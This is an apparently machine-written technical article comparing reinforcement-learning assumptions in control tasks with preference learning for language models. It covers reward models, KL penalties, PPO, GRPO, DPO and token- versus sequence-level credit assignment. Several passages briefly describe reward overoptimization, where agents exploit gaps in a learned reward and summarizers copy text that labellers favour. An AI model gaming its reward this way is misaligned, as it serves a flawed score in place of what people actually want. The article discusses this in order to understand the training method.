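# From Control Tasks to Text: Which Reinforcement Learning Assumptions Break in Preference Learning

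## How preference learning worked in control tasks and how it moved to text

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare two or more samples of that behaviour and pick the one they prefer. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the system to score well with the reward model. RLHF is useful when people can recognize good behaviour but can't write down a formula for it, as is the case for most of what they want from a chatbot.

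Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of preference learning in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari video games. Two years later OpenAI applied it to language models, and by 2022 it was the central step in training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Much of the method carried over unchanged, although it had been developed for problems in which a machine with no skill acts over hundreds of steps in a world it does not control and collects rewards along the way. A language model answering a question starts out fluent, and only the text changes as it writes. Examining whether the old assumptions still hold for language models requires some vocabulary from the control setting.

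### A cart, a pole and the basic terms

CartPole is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and a program pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The *state* consists of four numbers: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and the speed at which that angle changes. The two possible pushes are the *actions*. A *policy* gives each action a probability in each state, and in modern work the policy is a neural network. The *environment dynamics* are the rules that determine the next state after each push, in this case the laws of physics. The program usually has to find out by trial what a push does. In the usual version, each step with the pole still up brings a *reward* of 1. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track. States, actions, rewards and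 dynamics together make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP).

The aim is a high *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard form, which amounts to

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Discounting favours early rewards, and in tasks that never end it also keeps the sum finite. With γ = 1 there is no discounting and all rewards count the same.

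If the pole falls at step 80 because of a bad push at step 60, the rewards alone do not show which push was at fault. Working that out is the problem of *credit assignment*. Control algorithms usually use a *value function*, or *critic*, a second network that learns to estimate the future return from any state. With γ = 0.99, a pole that will stay up indefinitely is worth 100, and one that will fall in ten steps is worth a little under 10. The *advantage* of an action is how much better its return is, or is expected to be, than the average from that state. If the critic values a leaning pole at 40, and the program pushes left and then collects a return of 55, the push has an advantage of 15 and training makes it more likely.

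There are two ways to estimate that 55. One is to wait for the end of the episode and add up the rewards. This total is right on average but noisy, because it also reflects the luck of every later step. The other is to take only the next reward and add the critic's estimate of the rest. This reduces the noise (the *variance*) but introduces a systematic error (a *bias*) whenever the critic is wrong. Generalized advantage estimation, a common method, has a parameter λ that ranges from using the critic's estimate after a single step (λ = 0) to using the full return (λ = 1).

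### Comparing short clips

In CartPole the programmer supplies the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) hid the task's reward from the agent and used people's comparisons instead. Three processes ran side by side. In the first, a policy acted in a simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updated it to collect as much reward as possible, as predicted by a reward model. In the second, software cut pairs of short clips of the policy's behaviour and showed them to a person, who chose the better clip, declared a tie or answered "can't tell". In the third, supervised learning fitted the reward model to these comparisons. On the robot tasks, people made a quarter of their comparisons while the policy was still a random network and the rest as it improved, so the reward model and the policy changed together.

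The clips lasted one to two seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps for the robots and 25 for the games. The two clips in a pair generally began from different states, because the researchers did not assume they could reset the simulator to a chosen state. One clip might show a robot in full stride and the other a robot on its back. For the games, the researchers told labellers to judge only what happened in the clip and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation.

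The reward model gives a number r̂ to a single step, on the basis of what the agent observed and what it did. To get from steps to clips, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from the 1950s:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(sum of r̂ over clip 1) / [exp(sum of r̂ over clip 1) + exp(sum of r̂ over clip 2)]

If two clips have equal sums, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts r̂ until these probabilities fit the choices that people made. In practice, the researchers averaged three reward models and allowed for a 10% chance that a labeller had answered at random. Nobody scores single steps, but r̂ gives a reward for every step, which a standard control algorithm can use like any other reward. The sum over a clip is not discounted,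 but policy training used a discount of γ = 0.995 on the robots and 0.99 in the games.

The first tests covered eight simulated robot tasks, including a version of CartPole, and seven Atari games. All fifteen have a built-in score, so the researchers could measure how well an agent did on a goal it had never seen. To keep that goal hidden, they blacked out the score display in the games and removed the rule that ends an episode when a robot falls over, because such an ending would reveal that falling is bad.

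With 700 human comparisons per robot task, the agents nearly matched others trained on the true reward. With 1,400 artificial comparisons, which a program computed from the true reward, they did slightly better than those others, perhaps because the learned reward was also high for behaviour that usually comes shortly before success. Atari games were harder. On most of them, 5,500 human comparisons per game worked about as well as artificial ones or slightly worse. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 artificial comparisons matched or came close to those trained on the true reward. In Breakout and SpaceInvaders, agents trained on artificial comparisons improved a good deal but never caught up. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human comparisons outperformed those trained on the true reward, because labellers gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car, which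 random exploration seldom achieves. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which no score existed, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

Each curve for human labels comes from a single run, so the differences between games deserve little weight. It is much clearer that the method needed little human effort. A comparison took a labeller three to five seconds, no task needed more than about five hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

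The researchers found that two design choices mattered by removing them. On the robots, comparing single frames instead of clips would have required significantly more comparisons for the same result. When all the labels were collected at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the agents learned to exploit what it missed.

### Comparing whole responses

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. The policy was GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters that had already learned to predict the next *token* (a word or a piece of one) from a large body of web text. Labellers saw one prompt with four continuations and picked the best. The reward model took the prompt and the whole continuation and returned a single number. Training used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm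 from the control literature, with γ = 1. It ran for two million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one continuation.

About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change GPT-2's style. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful text and 86% when it was vivid description. Summarization took up to 60,000 comparisons, and the summaries were worse than their ratings indicated because the model mostly copied whole sentences from its source, which labellers liked. Ziegler and colleagues also tested whether labels had to keep arriving during training, as they had in the control work. Fresh labels improved the summaries but made no difference for style, and the system that combined labelling with training was hard to debug and made label quality hard to control. As a compromise, they recommended collecting a large batch of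 labels, training, and then collecting another.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) did this with closer supervision of the labellers. The team gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their policy started from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. Each token counted as a time step, but the policy received a reward only for the finished summary. People preferred the summaries from the team's 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rate by about five percentage points.

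With InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, went from summaries to almost anything that a customer might type. Their three steps became the standard pipeline:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and the pretrained model (here GPT-3) learns to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
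2. Reward modelling. Contractors rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, and a reward model learns from the pairs under the Bradley-Terry model. This stage used 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model writes responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO updates the policy.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a result that did much to establish the method. Ouyang and colleagues describe their setting as a "bandit environment", with one decision and one reward, although PPO treated every token as a separate action.

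Lambert reports that by 2026 the pipeline for leading models had grown to many rounds of training, which include both preference learning and reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers. The third step above is still the core of preference learning.

### The training objective

The reinforcement learning step for InstructGPT looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] + c E[ log π(z) ]

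Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is the current policy's response to it, and E is an average over many samples. The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score for the whole response. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty compares the policy with a reference policy π_ref, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. If the policy has become 1,000 times more likely than the reference to write a certain response, the logarithm of that ratio is about 6.9, and with InstructGPT's setting of β = 0.02 the penalty lowers the response's reward by about 0.14 points.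 Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from settling on a single type of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores are unreliable on very different text, and optimizing for them there leads to *overoptimization*, where the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

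The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. PPO implementations use this to apply the KL penalty at every token, and they add the reward model's score at the last one.

In the third term, z is a passage of pretraining text. The term rewards the policy for still predicting such text well, and c is its weight (27.8 for InstructGPT). Ouyang and colleagues added it because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at several standard language tests, and a stronger KL penalty did not fix this. The term is optional, and textbook versions of the objective usually omit it.

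The early control experiments didn't need this kind of penalty because their networks started from random weights and had no existing abilities to preserve. The penalty is no longer universal in text either. In the 2025 version of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that many teams turn it off entirely when training reasoning models with automatic checkers.

### Five algorithms

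The objective does not specify how to improve the policy. Five algorithms come up repeatedly in research on preference learning for text, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) still treats all five as working options.

REINFORCE is the simplest method, and it has no critic to train. The model writes a response, and the update changes the probability of that response in proportion to its reward. Subtracting a *baseline*, such as the average reward so far, makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

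*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO uses a critic to estimate advantages and clips the update, so once an action has become, say, 20% more or less likely than under the previous policy, moving its probability further in the same direction brings no gain. On seven robot tasks, PPO with clipping averaged 0.82 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0. Without clipping or a penalty, the same method averaged −0.39, mostly because it collapsed on one task.

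RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other responses as each one's baseline. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the best one has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of 4. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) brought RLOO into preference learning as a substitute for PPO that uses less memory. PPO can require four large models in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the critic and the reward model.

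*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO also drops the critic and compares responses within a group, but it subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. The best response in the example therefore gets an advantage of about 1.6. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt, which cancels when two responses to that prompt are compared. DPO therefore trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring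 both against their probabilities under the reference policy.

### Six assumptions to test

Lambert lists most of the differences between standard reinforcement learning and its use on language models. A list alone does not show which differences matter, since an algorithm may work well outside the conditions it was designed for.

Researchers can test preference learning more easily in games than in text. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up to the first control experiments, notes that a game supplies a true reward, which researchers can use to measure progress objectively and to generate artificial comparisons for quick experiments. Text has no equivalent for most requests. Ziegler and colleagues built a substitute by using a sentiment classifier in place of the human, and found that 20,000 to 60,000 comparisons were enough to optimize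 its score nearly as well as direct access to the score did. For most prompts, researchers could judge InstructGPT only by other people's opinions, and the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

| Assumption | Control tasks | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | A random network with no skill | A pretrained language model, usually after supervised fine-tuning |
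| Dynamics | Physics or game rules, unknown to the agent, determine the next state | Each token joins the text so far; the response does not affect the next prompt |
| Reward timing | A predicted reward at every step | One score after the last token, plus a KL charge at each token |
| Discounting | γ = 0.995 (robots) or 0.99 (Atari) | γ = 1 |
| Unit compared | Clips of one to two seconds, generally from different starting states | Whole responses to the same prompt |
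| Availability of a true reward | A built-in score for most tasks, hidden from the agent but open to the researchers | None for most requests; human judgement takes its place |

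## Theory: a response as one action or as many

Most of the differences in the table depend on what counts as an action when a language model writes. If each token is an action, a response is an episode of many steps, and discounting, critics and credit assignment can all apply across those steps. If the whole response is one action, there are no later steps to discount and no separate actions to divide credit among. Researchers use both descriptions, sometimes in the same paper. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), for example, notes alongside its pseudocode that it will "freely move between" the two. This is harmless under some conditions, but under others the two descriptions lead to different training.

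### Two definitions

In the *token-level view*, writing is an MDP with many steps. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, define it as follows:

- The state s_t consists of the prompt x and the tokens written so far.
- The action y_t is the next token.
- The dynamics append that token to the text, with certainty.
- The reward is 0 for every token except the end-of-sequence token, which brings R(x, y), the score of the finished response y.
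- There is no discounting.

In the *sequence-level view*, the problem is a *contextual bandit*, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The learner sees a context (the prompt x), chooses one action (the whole response y) and receives one reward, R(x, y). Then the episode is over. The number of actions is enormous: with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. No network could list a probability for each, so the policy builds its choice from smaller ones:

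π(y|x) = π(y₁|s₁) × π(y₂|s₂) × … × π(y_T|s_T)

This view yields a bandit only when the model responds once. *SeeUPO* (2026) points out that in a conversation with several turns, each response is one step in an MDP, and the replies provide real transitions between states.

The bandit description comes from machine translation. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) trained a system using only scores for the translations it proposed, without showing it correct ones. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) extended the idea to neural networks. For each French sentence, the model sampled one English translation, received one score and adjusted the probability of the whole translation. The scores came from BLEU, an automatic measure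 of overlap with a reference translation, in place of a human judge. Adapting the model from parliamentary debates to TED talks in this way raised BLEU by up to 5.89 points. The 2017 paper also described a version that learns from pairwise preferences. Like later preference learning on text, the method needed a model that already had some skill.

InstructGPT combines the two views. Ouyang and colleagues call the task a bandit but train with token-level PPO, which clips the change in each token's probability at 20%. A critic with six billion parameters, initialized as a copy of the reward model, estimates the value of unfinished responses. Whether combining the two views is sound depends on how far they agree.

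### Where the two views agree

With a single reward at the end and no discounting, the rewards in an episode sum to R(x, y). Both views therefore have the same objective, which is to maximize the policy's average score.

The gradients agree too. Write ∇log π for the change in the network's parameters that most increases the log-probability of a choice. REINFORCE then estimates the gradient of the objective J in one of two ways:

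Sequence view: ∇J = E[ R(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) ]

Token view: ∇J = E[ G₁ ∇log π(y₁|s₁) + G₂ ∇log π(y₂|s₂) + … + G_T ∇log π(y_T|s_T) ]

Here G_t is the *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from token t onwards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) spells out the step that connects the two lines. All the reward comes at the end, so G_t equals R(x, y) for every token. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the gradients of the token log-probabilities add up to ∇log π(y|x). The two estimates are therefore equal for every response, not just on average.

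The sequence and token views differ once a baseline is used. In the sequence view, the baseline can depend on the prompt, while in the token view it can also depend on the text so far, as a critic's estimate does. Neither kind changes the average gradient. Making one option more likely makes the others less likely, and because the baseline doesn't depend on the current choice, its contributions cancel when averaged over the policy's own choices.

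### A two-token example

Suppose a response has two tokens, each either A or B. The policy writes A first with probability 0.6, and after an A it writes another A with probability 0.5. The response AA earns a reward of 1, and every other response earns 0. The average reward is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

For the first token, the network outputs a number called a *logit* for A, which it converts to a probability. At a probability of 0.6, a small increase in the logit raises the probability by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 times as much. Half of the responses that begin with A earn the reward, so the gradient used to train this logit is 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12.

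In the sequence view, the natural baseline is the average reward of 0.3, and both tokens of a response receive the same advantage. In the token view with exact values, each token has its own advantage. The value is 0.3 at the start, 0.5 if the first token is A, and 0 if it is B.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Sequence view, each token | Token view, first token | Token view, second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
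| AA | 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| AB | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| B, then either | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

The difference is clearest in the response AB, where the first token was a good choice and the second a bad one. The sequence view assigns −0.3 to both tokens, while the token view assigns +0.2 to the A and −0.5 to the B. But AA is as common as AB, so the sequence view's average credit for a first A is the mean of +0.7 and −0.3, which is also +0.2. Both views give an average gradient of 0.12 on the first logit.

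The two views differ in how noisy their estimates of that gradient are. Across responses, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.16 in the sequence view and 0.05 in the exact token view. The variance is eleven times as large in the sequence view, so it needs eleven times as many samples for the same precision on this token. In a response of several hundred tokens, the sequence view's credit for an early token also depends on the random sampling of every token after it. The exact token view avoids this, but only because the example supplies the value of each unfinished response, which a real system has to estimate.

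The two views also agree on the KL penalty. On average,

KL for the whole response = E[ KL at s₁ + KL at s₂ + … + KL at s_T ]

where the average is over texts that the current policy writes. Suppose the reference policy writes A first with probability 0.5 and a second A with probability 0.25, and matches the policy after a B. The divergence is 0.020 at the first token and 0.144 after an A, a state that the policy reaches 60% of the time. The total is 0.020 + 0.6 × 0.144 = 0.106, the same as a direct calculation over whole responses gives. PPO charges a token only for its own share of the penalty and for later ones, whereas the sequence view charges it for the entire sum. The earlier shares do not depend on the current token, so they act as a baseline and drop out on average.

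### What breaks the equivalence

*Discounting.* With γ = 0.99 per token, a score of 1 at the end of a 300-token response is worth 0.05 at the first token. A discounted objective therefore favours short responses when scores are positive and long ones when they are negative, even though the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. The sequence view has only one step, so γ has no effect. InstructGPT avoided this length bias by not discounting.

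*Bootstrapping* means relying on the critic's estimate of the next state's value. Suppose the critic in the example wrongly values a response beginning with A at 0.2 instead of 0.5. With λ = 0, the first A gets an advantage of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so training treats a good token as a bad one, and the average gradient falls from 0.12 to 0.048. With λ = 1, the critic would only provide a baseline, and a wrong baseline adds noise but no bias.

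The equivalence between the sequence and token views assumes that the current policy generated the responses. Researchers often make several updates from one batch, so by the later updates the policy has changed. The standard correction weights each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. The sequence view uses one ratio for the whole response, while the token view uses a separate ratio for each token. Han and Hu show that the token ratios give the gradient of a different objective, because they correct for changes in which token the policy picks in a given state but not for changes in how often it reaches that state.

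The two corrections are close only when the policy has barely changed. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) writes each token's ratio as 1 + δ_t. The ratio for the whole response is the product of these terms. For small δ_t, the product is approximately 1 plus the sum of the δ_t, and the token-level objective uses this approximation. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.1% more likely, the product is 2.7 and the approximation is 2. At 1% per token, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation is 11. The exact ratio is not much use by then either, because a few responses with huge weights would dominate the average.

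Even new samples don't come from exactly the distribution being trained, because large systems generate text with one piece of software and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities. Zheng and colleagues stress-tested this mismatch by training a 30-billion-parameter model on automatically checked mathematics problems, with lower numerical precision for generation than for training. Training soon collapsed when they left out the correction for the mismatch.

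Clipping each token separately can still let the probability of the whole response change a lot. If each of a response's 100 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the response becomes 2.7 times as likely, but no token comes near InstructGPT's 20% limit. The same limit on the whole response would have stopped the update much earlier. While all samples are fresh, every ratio of new to old probability is 1 and clipping does nothing, so its importance depends on how far the policy moves between batches. Han and Hu find that once an algorithm clips or caps the ratios, adding a constant to every reward changes the average gradient. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the constant, but with token-level ratios this generally leaves some bias.

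GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, then averages over the tokens of that response before averaging over the group. Each token's weight is therefore the advantage divided by the response's length, so GRPO in effect optimizes the advantage per token instead of the advantage of the response. Liu and colleagues show that this favours short correct answers over long ones and discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. For example, a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but −0.001 if it has 1,000.

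Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), drops this division. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard. For example, a prompt that the model answers correctly one time in eight counts about 1.5 times as much as one it answers correctly half the time. If a reward model replaced the checker, the same division would magnify small score differences between nearly equal responses. Han and Hu show that the gradient of Dr. GRPO differs from that of RLOO, an older method, only by a constant factor, which the learning rate can absorb.

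The length division predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO and found it in all of them, though PPO's published objective doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every training text has the same length.

They also tested the effect by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with an automatic checker. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO, length rose with the reward but did not keep growing in this way, and incorrect responses were much shorter than under GRPO. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also reports that incorrect responses from a small model under GRPO tended to be longer than correct ones. That result alone is weak evidence, since hard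 problems may produce both long answers and wrong ones. The comparison between GRPO and Dr. GRPO is stronger evidence because it uses the same problems for both.

Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their larger model, where adding the length division left training stable but lowered performance. Many teams have since abandoned it, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, lists seven other methods without it. All these experiments use automatic checkers. The arithmetic holds for any reward, but the experiments don't show how much length bias the division adds in preference learning, where reward models often already favor long answers.

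### The case for rewarding every token

If the two views agree under a single final reward, treating text as an MDP has no benefit by itself. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, argue that the token-level view becomes much more powerful once every token has its own reward. They see a mismatch between PPO, an algorithm for problems with many rewarded steps, and a learned reward that arrives only at the last token. Infrequent rewards make it harder for a learner to find good behaviour.

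To measure the loss, Zhong and colleagues set up a search problem in which the learner tries responses one at a time to find the best one. Each response has H tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of A. A very good language model, π*, defines the reward of a response as log π*(y|x), which splits exactly into a reward of log π*(y_t|s_t) for each token. A learner that sees only the total reward may have to try all A^H responses, but if it sees the reward of every token, A^(ξ+1) tries are enough (or A^H, if that is smaller). The number ξ describes how strongly π* favours its best responses, on the assumption that at least one response has a probability of A^(−ξ) or more.

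The learner needs fewer tries because it can rule out many responses at once. A text's probability can only fall as the text gets longer, so once the token rewards show that an opening's probability is below A^(−ξ), no response with that opening can be the best, and the learner can skip them all. With a vocabulary of A = 10 tokens, responses of 20 tokens and ξ = 3, the learner needs 10,000 tries instead of 10²⁰.

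The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on giving the learner the exact value of log π* for every token it submits. A person who compares two responses doesn't provide those values. The proposition therefore compares rich feedback with poor feedback, and is little evidence about whether an MDP is a better description than a bandit. A token-level MDP with a single final reward would need A^H tries too. That number also assumes that trying one response reveals nothing about similar ones. A pretrained model begins with most of its probability on sensible text and generalizes from one response to another, so in practice it needs far fewer than A^H tries to learn from a final reward.

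A second theorem by Zhong and colleagues is closer to preference learning, because the learner has only comparisons of whole responses. The learner fits a token-level reward to these comparisons, then finds the best policy for a cautious version of that reward. The gap between this policy and the best possible one typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The theorem assumes that a token's reward is a linear function of known features and that the comparisons cover the kind of text the best policy would write. It shows that learning token rewards from comparisons can work under these conditions, but not that a reward for the whole response would have done worse.

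The practical algorithm, Reinforced Token Optimization, takes its token rewards from a model trained with DPO, whose objective can also be read at the token level. The DPO training data contains only comparisons of whole responses, and the algorithm uses no additional human feedback. Any benefit must therefore come from how the DPO model spreads the information in those comparisons over the tokens.

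### The argument that this is supervised learning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, go in the opposite direction. They examine reasoning models trained with GRPO and automatic checkers, and argue that the MDP in this work is *degenerate*, meaning that it is a many-step problem in form only. They attribute this to two assumptions, that the state is only the list of past actions and that every token gets an equal share of the final result. Under these assumptions, writing a response amounts to assembling one big action, and the problem is a contextual bandit.

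From there they reduce GRPO to a form of supervised learning. The steps are short:

1. Drop the KL penalty, and assume that no token's probability has changed enough for clipping to matter.
2. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so move the advantage outside the sum over tokens.
3. The checker gives only 1 or 0, so all correct responses to a prompt share one positive advantage and all incorrect responses share one negative advantage.
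4. The update then raises the likelihood of the correct responses and lowers that of the incorrect ones.

This resembles *filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model writes answers, a checker discards the wrong ones, the model learns to imitate the rest, and the cycle repeats. Samineni and colleagues add a variant that also trains the model away from the wrong answers. GRPO's weights depend on how often the model succeeds. At a success rate of 20%, a correct response has an advantage of +2 and an incorrect one −0.5. Their variant always weights correct and incorrect responses equally, at 0.5. It keeps clipping and the correction for old samples, and like their version of GRPO, it skips prompts where all responses are correct or all are incorrect.

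They compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on Countdown, a task of combining three or four numbers to reach a target number. The table gives the percentage of test problems that two sizes of Qwen2.5 solved.

| Training method | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| Filtered, correct answers only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
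| Filtered, incorrect answers only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |
| Filtered, both | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |

On GSM8K, all the methods work about equally well, even training only on mistakes. The two larger models tested on it, with seven and eight billion parameters, also did about as well with the two-sided variant as with GRPO or PPO. The methods differ more on Countdown. GRPO and the two-sided variant are level with the smaller model, but GRPO leads by 5.5 points with the larger one, which is more than the random choice of about 1,000 test problems would usually produce. The two-sided variant has an even bigger lead with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After training on GSM8K, that model solved 49% of a harder set of mathematics problems with the two-sided variant and 34% with GRPO, compared with 41% before training. "Comparable" is a fair summary of most of these results, but they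 do not show that the methods are equivalent.

REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and a fixed baseline of 0.5 gives correct answers a weight of +0.5 and incorrect answers a weight of −0.5. The two-sided variant uses these same weights, so it is also a policy-gradient method, and the experiment mostly compares two ways of choosing a baseline and a scale. Equal scores would therefore not show that GRPO is something other than reinforcement learning.

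The same reduction is possible in control. When REINFORCE trains a policy on CartPole, it raises or lowers the log-likelihood of each push in proportion to the return that followed. This is also weighted supervised learning on the policy's own behaviour. If the only reward were 1 for keeping the pole up to the end and 0 for failing, the update would separate successful episodes from failed ones, just as GRPO does with answers. Samineni and colleagues suggest that GRPO may only refine abilities the pretrained model already has. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the form of the update, because policy-gradient methods in control start from random networks with no abilities to refine.

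Their objection to equal credit has a similar weakness. They write that GRPO rewards all tokens alike without considering the return-to-go from intermediate states. In ordinary CartPole, the return-to-go differs between steps, because a push at step 60 can't affect the rewards of the first 59. When the only reward comes at the end, the return-to-go is the same at every step, in a game or a text. REINFORCE then requires giving every token the full advantage of the response, as GRPO does. GRPO does leave out the *expected* return from each unfinished response. As the two-token example shows, this makes the gradient noisier but still right on average.

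This matters for their claim that the responses of reasoning models grow mainly because of equal credit combined with scaling by length. On Countdown, incorrect responses became much longer under GRPO and the two-sided variant, while correct ones grew only slightly. When the model trained on correct answers alone, neither kind grew much. These results fit the explanation that pushing the model away from wrong answers drives the growth, but they don't show whether equal credit or the length division is responsible. Dr. GRPO keeps equal credit and removes the division, and Liu and colleagues found that this was enough to stop the runaway growth, so the division is the more likely cause.

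The reduction also fits preference learning less well than it fits reasoning with a checker. A reward model gives a different score to almost every response, so the responses don't fall into two groups that can be filtered. The preference learning objective also usually includes the KL penalty that Samineni and colleagues drop.

With one response and one final reward, the task is a contextual bandit, but calling it "degenerate" overstates how unusual this is. Any control task with a fixed starting state and deterministic dynamics can be restated as a single choice of a whole sequence of actions. Intermediate states can still differ in value after this restatement. In the example, a response that begins with A has a value of 0.5 and one that begins with B has a value of 0 under either description. GRPO ignores such differences by design, while PPO trains a critic to estimate them.

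## Theory: an environment that only appends tokens

In the token-level view, the environment only adds the chosen token to the text. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives these dynamics as f(s, a) = s|a, where the bar joins the token a to the end of the text s.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls such deterministic transitions a key distinction from typical reinforcement learning, because all the randomness within an episode comes from the policy. The only other randomness is in the choice of prompt, which happens before the episode begins.

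Deterministic control tasks are not unusual. In the standard CartPole simulator, the same push from the same state always has the same effect. Unlike in text generation, though, the learner doesn't know that effect in advance, normally can't jump to a state of its choice, and may pass through almost the same state many times.

Because the environment only appends tokens, its dynamics don't have to be learned. Some control algorithms train a network to predict the next state and then plan with it, and the network's errors add up over a long plan. A program that searches through possible continuations of a text makes no such errors, but it still needs a way to judge which unfinished texts are promising.

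### Starting in the middle

Known dynamics also let a program restore any state. To resume a response after its 40th token, the program feeds the model the prompt and the first 40 tokens. Engineers can't return a physical robot to the middle of a stumble, and most control algorithms, including PPO, assume that every episode begins from one of the usual starting states.

Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, built a training method, DR-PO, on this property:

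1. Train a reward model on human comparisons, as usual.
2. Pick a stored response at random and cut it off at a random point.
3. Let the current policy write the rest, and score the result with the reward model and a KL penalty.
4. Update the policy with PPO or a similar algorithm, and return to step 2.

Ordinary PPO is the case in which every cut falls directly after the prompt. With resets, the policy can train on the end of a good response before it can write a good beginning. By contrast, an agent in a video game without resets has to survive the first two levels before it can learn anything about the third.

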